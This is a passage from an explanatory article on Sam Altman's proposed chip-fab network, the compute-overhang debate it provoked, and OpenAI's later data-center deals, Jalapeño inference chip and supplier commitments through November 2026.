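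Altman's defenders reasonably replied that an overhang consists of unused capacity, and AI companies were so short of chips that they would use new ones immediately. As each fab opened, developers would train somewhat larger models, see what went wrong and adjust. The fabs would also open over many years, so $7 trillion's worth of supply would not arrive at once. The industry's complaints of scarcity by 2026 support part of this argument, and the title of Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reflects the change.

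But chips can be in constant use and still amount to an overhang. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it. Alexander's rough figures for GPT-4 show the scale. By the higher of two estimates, OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, over six months. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the finished model, so the same machines could process about 39 trillion tokens in the next six months. That is enough for roughly 250,000 copies, each producing ten tokens a second around the clock. The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Still, if a model could do a researcher's job, its developer would have a very large research staff as soon as training ended, without buying another chip, and more fabs would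 make that staff larger.

Companies can also move chips from one job to another. An accelerator that runs ChatGPT today could train a new kind of model tomorrow, so the potential for a sudden jump depends on the total stock of suitable chips, not just the idle ones. Hadshar and Lintz defended a version of Altman's argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, but they listed sudden increases in the money available for computing as one way the supply of computing could jump, and Altman's plan would have been an example if it had worked quickly.

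The charge is therefore mostly right. More fabs would have sped up AI progress if a lack of chips was holding it back, leaving less time to learn from each system. If the constraint was a lack of ideas, more fabs would have added to the stock of hardware available to exploit the next one. Using the chips at once would have made a sudden leap less likely, but it would not have preserved the slow growth in supply that made Altman's original argument reassuring. Altman had also suggested in his essay that leading developers might one day need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models. Such an agreement would be harder to keep with far more chips in the world.

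OpenAI later came to expect AGI to arrive through steady improvement rather than one dramatic breakthrough, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI is right, overhangs matter less because no single discovery would put all the hardware to new use at once, but the overall speed of progress would still matter.

Instead of Altman's plan, Alexander wanted ordinary investment to expand chip production piecemeal, which he thought would take decades and give people more time to prepare. By 2026, however, spending exceeded $1 trillion a year, and the industry was building very fast without Altman's factory network. Rejecting the plan kept one man from organizing the build-out, but it gave people much less extra time than Alexander had hoped.

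A LessWrong reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that anyone should take the plan so literally. The reader wrote that Altman was good at persuasion and might not want what he said he wanted. The same doubt applies to Altman's 2023 essay. He wrote it for a public worried about AI but pitched the factories to potential investors, and he may have chosen his arguments to suit each audience. His critics could show that the arguments conflicted, but they could not show that he had changed his mind about overhangs, because they did not know how much he had believed that argument in the first place.

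## What followed, spring 2024 to December 2026

### From Tokyo to the White House

By the spring of 2024 OpenAI was taking its plan to governments as well as investors, and the talks were mostly about data centers. In Tokyo its executives proposed sites that would draw power from nuclear plants closed after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. According to the New York Times article in the Oman Observer, a Japanese official laughed when they asked for 5 gigawatts, about a thousand times what an average data center uses. In Germany they discussed a data center in the North Sea that would take 7 gigawatts from offshore wind turbines, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

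By September Altman had scaled his ambition down from trillions to "hundreds of billions of dollars" and planned to win over US officials by building in the United States first, partly because of Washington's worries about the UAE. That month he took a study, "Infrastructure Is Destiny", to a White House meeting attended by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The study proposed data centers that would each cost about 20 times as much as the most powerful ones then running. Altman told the officials that such projects would create as many as 500,000 jobs and help re-industrialize the country. OpenAI also hired Chris Lehane, a lawyer from the Clinton White House, to run its global policy, and two Commerce Department staff who had worked on the CHIPS Act, a law meant to increase American chip manufacturing.

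In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion. The plan included no money for chip factories, and its $500 billion total was about 7 percent of the $7 trillion.

### The end of the fab plan

By then, OpenAI had dropped its factory plan "for now" because a network of fabs would cost too much and take too long, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024), published at the end of October. The sources said OpenAI itself had considered the network, whereas the first reports had not made clear whether OpenAI would own any of it. OpenAI declined to comment.

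OpenAI's finances make the decision easy to understand. The company expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and a single leading-edge fab would have cost $20 billion to $30 billion, or five to eight times its annual sales. It could afford to design a chip, however. It had a team of about 20 people, led by engineers who had built TPUs at Google, and had worked for months with Broadcom, an American company that helps other firms prepare chip designs for manufacture. Through Broadcom, OpenAI had secured capacity at TSMC to produce its first chip in 2026.

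"For now" left room to return to the idea, but every chip OpenAI has announced since then depends on another company's factory. Altman still wanted more fabs. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he discussed Intel as an alternative manufacturer but said he would rather see TSMC expand, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Tech Giants Should Rely on TSMC*.

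### Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled the chip, called Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI designed it for inference, or running finished models. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica works on the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process.

Inference has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory. During this second stage, the arithmetic units often sit idle, waiting for data. Jalapeño's designers divided the chip into slices, each with its own nearby section of fast memory, so that data travels less. A grid of arithmetic units holds the parameters in place while other data flows past them. Google's TPUs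 belong to the same broad family, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Jalapeño is close to what Altman had pitched to investors in 2023, a TPU-like chip that would make ChatGPT cheaper to run.

In August, OpenAI published measurements in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It ran three open-weight models on Jalapeño and compared the results with those of Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 and GB300 systems.

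| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt (Jalapeño / Nvidia) | Seconds per response (Jalapeño / Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 / 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 / 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 / 5.31 |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work for the same power and answered 1.7 to 3.6 times faster, but not both at once. A chip does the most work when it handles many users' requests together, which makes each user wait longer. OpenAI also published a 104-fold advantage in output for DeepSeek R1. That figure compares the two systems at the Nvidia system's fastest response speed, where the Nvidia system's total output is very low, so it is a poor guide to the savings OpenAI can expect across its business.

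Engineers from SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) confirmed the runs but noted that OpenAI had supplied all the numbers. The tests used single prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. An AI agent works through many steps with a long and growing record, which strains other parts of the system. SemiAnalysis had seen no results for that kind of work.

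They also thought Blackwell was the wrong chip to compare with Jalapeño. Nvidia was already starting to ship Blackwell's successor, Rubin, which uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with Rubin's best public results, Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, at about the same cost per token. Rubin's results relied on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Jalapeño did not yet use this technique, which Shan and colleagues estimated cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five. If OpenAI gets it working, Jalapeño should be clearly cheaper to run than Rubin was in mid-2026, though Nvidia's software will improve too. Part of the saving comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's.

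OpenAI said it went from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan and colleagues counted about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures probably start from different events, and either is fast for a first chip.

The chip has changed little about OpenAI's supply so far. OpenAI planned to install a limited number of systems by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected most production to come at the end of 2027. Jalapeño is not designed for training, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) noted. OpenAI does not plan to sell the chip to other companies. Richard Ho, who runs the hardware program, told Axios that OpenAI needed too many itself. Microsoft was expected to buy 40 percent of the chips, according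 to The Decoder, presumably for data centers that serve OpenAI's models. TechInsights also saw a benefit in bargaining, since a customer with its own working chip can ask Nvidia for better prices.

OpenAI's second generation of chips is well advanced, and Samsung may make some of them. On 9 September Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, spoke of "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing", but did not elaborate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Working with Samsung on Next-Generation Chips, Deepening Cooperation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* interpreted this as Samsung's foundry working alongside TSMC, but was unsure whether Samsung would make more Jalapeños or a different processor. Samsung also makes memory, and SemiAnalysis thought it was the likely supplier of Jalapeño's,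 so it is unclear from Kim's statement how much of the next chip Samsung will manufacture. Samsung, a possible partner in Altman's fab network in January 2024, now seems likely to become a supplier without OpenAI having to finance a factory.

### Emirati money

MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and three months later was one of Stargate's four founding investors. Altman had first wanted Emirati money for chip plants, but through Stargate, MGX was helping to pay for data centers in the United States, where US officials had less reason to worry about who could use the chips.

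In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. They planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. By the time of the announcement, G42 had sold its Chinese investments, and the US government was willing to approve the project.

Altman was back in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 to sign agreements on energy, government and investment. Under the main one, OpenAI and G42 will deploy AI across the operations of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). That makes the UAE a customer for OpenAI's software as well as a source of capital. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a part in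 a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The whole round would be two to four times the sum Altman had discussed with G42 in 2023, but would pay for only about half a gigawatt of data center at the prices of the time.

### How much computing $7 trillion would buy

A gigawatt of data center capacity, including the chips, costs roughly $50 billion. The Daily Star's *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom* used that price for OpenAI's deals in 2025, and Stargate's $500 billion for about 10 gigawatts comes to the same price per gigawatt. At that price, $7 trillion would buy 140 gigawatts. If 36 fabs cost $1.55 trillion, the highest estimate, the remaining money would buy 109 gigawatts.

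The price had risen a great deal, at least on paper. The study Altman showed the White House put 5 gigawatts at $100 billion, or $20 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, $7 trillion would have bought 350 gigawatts. The study allowed only $50,000 for each of its 2 million chips, including the server, the building and the cooling. That was probably too optimistic, and any estimate of the whole plan that used similar prices may have been too optimistic as well.

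OpenAI's own plans reached about a fifth of the 140 gigawatts. In November 2025 Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. At $50 billion a gigawatt, $1.4 trillion buys 28 gigawatts. Particle News counted more than 30 gigawatts across Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Oracle, but that total may include some capacity twice, because Oracle supplies data centers, which need chips from the other three.

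Some of these commitments are firmer than others. AMD signed a definitive agreement in October 2025, while Broadcom and OpenAI announced only a term sheet, an outline of a deal, according to 3DTested. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras, a smaller chipmaker, is worth $10 billion.

| Supplier or site | Announced capacity | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 GW in 2025, about 12 GW by August 2026 | Deployments planned through 2030 |
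| AMD | 6 GW | Definitive agreement; first racks running by November 2026 |
| Broadcom (Jalapeño and successors) | 10 GW | Term sheet in October 2025; engineering samples in August 2026 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | Agreement for supply until 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 0.2 GW planned for 2026 |

Stargate UAE also needs chips, so its gigawatt should not be added to the suppliers' total. The four chip deals come to almost 29 gigawatts, or $1.44 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's computing capacity in 2025 at about 1.9 gigawatts, roughly 7 percent of the chip deals and little more than 1 percent of what $7 trillion would buy at the same price.

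Building what had been announced depended on finding someone to pay for it. OpenAI and Broadcom had presented their partnership as a done deal, but Gardizy later reported in The Information that it had run into an $18 billion financing problem (*OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*). To encourage OpenAI to buy its chips, AMD offered it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares almost for free as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises, which The Daily Star called effectively a rebate. Nvidia went further and guaranteed about $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, according to an interviewer's figure in *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026). In 2024 no company of that size had backed Altman's factories. Now his main supplier was willing to, but Nvidia could lose both a customer and the money it has guaranteed if OpenAI's revenue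 disappoints.

OpenAI has also reduced its spending target at least once. In February 2026 it reportedly told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, less than half of the earlier $1.4 trillion, though over a shorter period. By late summer TechInsights estimated that the Nvidia partnership alone could reach $600 billion by 2030, which matches 12 gigawatts at $50 billion each. Either the plan had grown again or the two figures measure different things. The cost per gigawatt covers building and equipping the capacity, whereas OpenAI often rents capacity and pays for it over many years.

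### Altman's warning to chip suppliers

In November 2026 Altman reportedly told Samsung managers that suppliers were counting some of the AI industry's demand for memory twice (Dobler, 2026, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*). At an event held by the news outlet Semafor on 16 November, he explained that there were now "many people making chips, all talking to the silicon supply chain" and "assuming that we’re going to buy all of their chips" (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the few other big buyers would not need everything that every vendor hoped to sell them.

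Suppose an AI lab will install 10 gigawatts of chips, and four chip designers each expect to supply half of them. Each designer reserves fab capacity and memory for 5 gigawatts, so the foundries and memory makers see demand for 20 gigawatts. The designers ordered in good faith, but half of their orders are for chips the lab will not buy.

Order books in 2026 did not rule this out. The memory maker Micron had commitments for more than 75 percent of its fiscal 2027 shipments and could not see when supply would catch up with demand. AMD said demand exceeded supply. Commitments like Micron's are firmer than forecasts, but many of the companies making them still have to sell their products to the same few labs. Nvidia expected labs that it backs financially to provide "roughly a quarter of our business next year", Duprey reported.

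OpenAI had helped to create the problem by signing deals with three chip suppliers while developing its own chip with a fourth. Anthropic had confirmed in August that it was looking into designing chips too. Altman could also benefit from the warning, because a memory maker that doubts its order book may accept a lower price. But if Samsung responded by building less, OpenAI could face a worse shortage later, so self-interest does not fully explain what he said.

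TSMC's executives had raised much the same doubt about Altman's own demand in 2024. He had not fully come round to their view. He told the Semafor audience that the data center build-out was solid and that demand for computing should keep growing in the long run, but he questioned whether supply and demand would match over shorter periods. A bad year or two can be very expensive for a fab's owner even if Altman is right about the long run.
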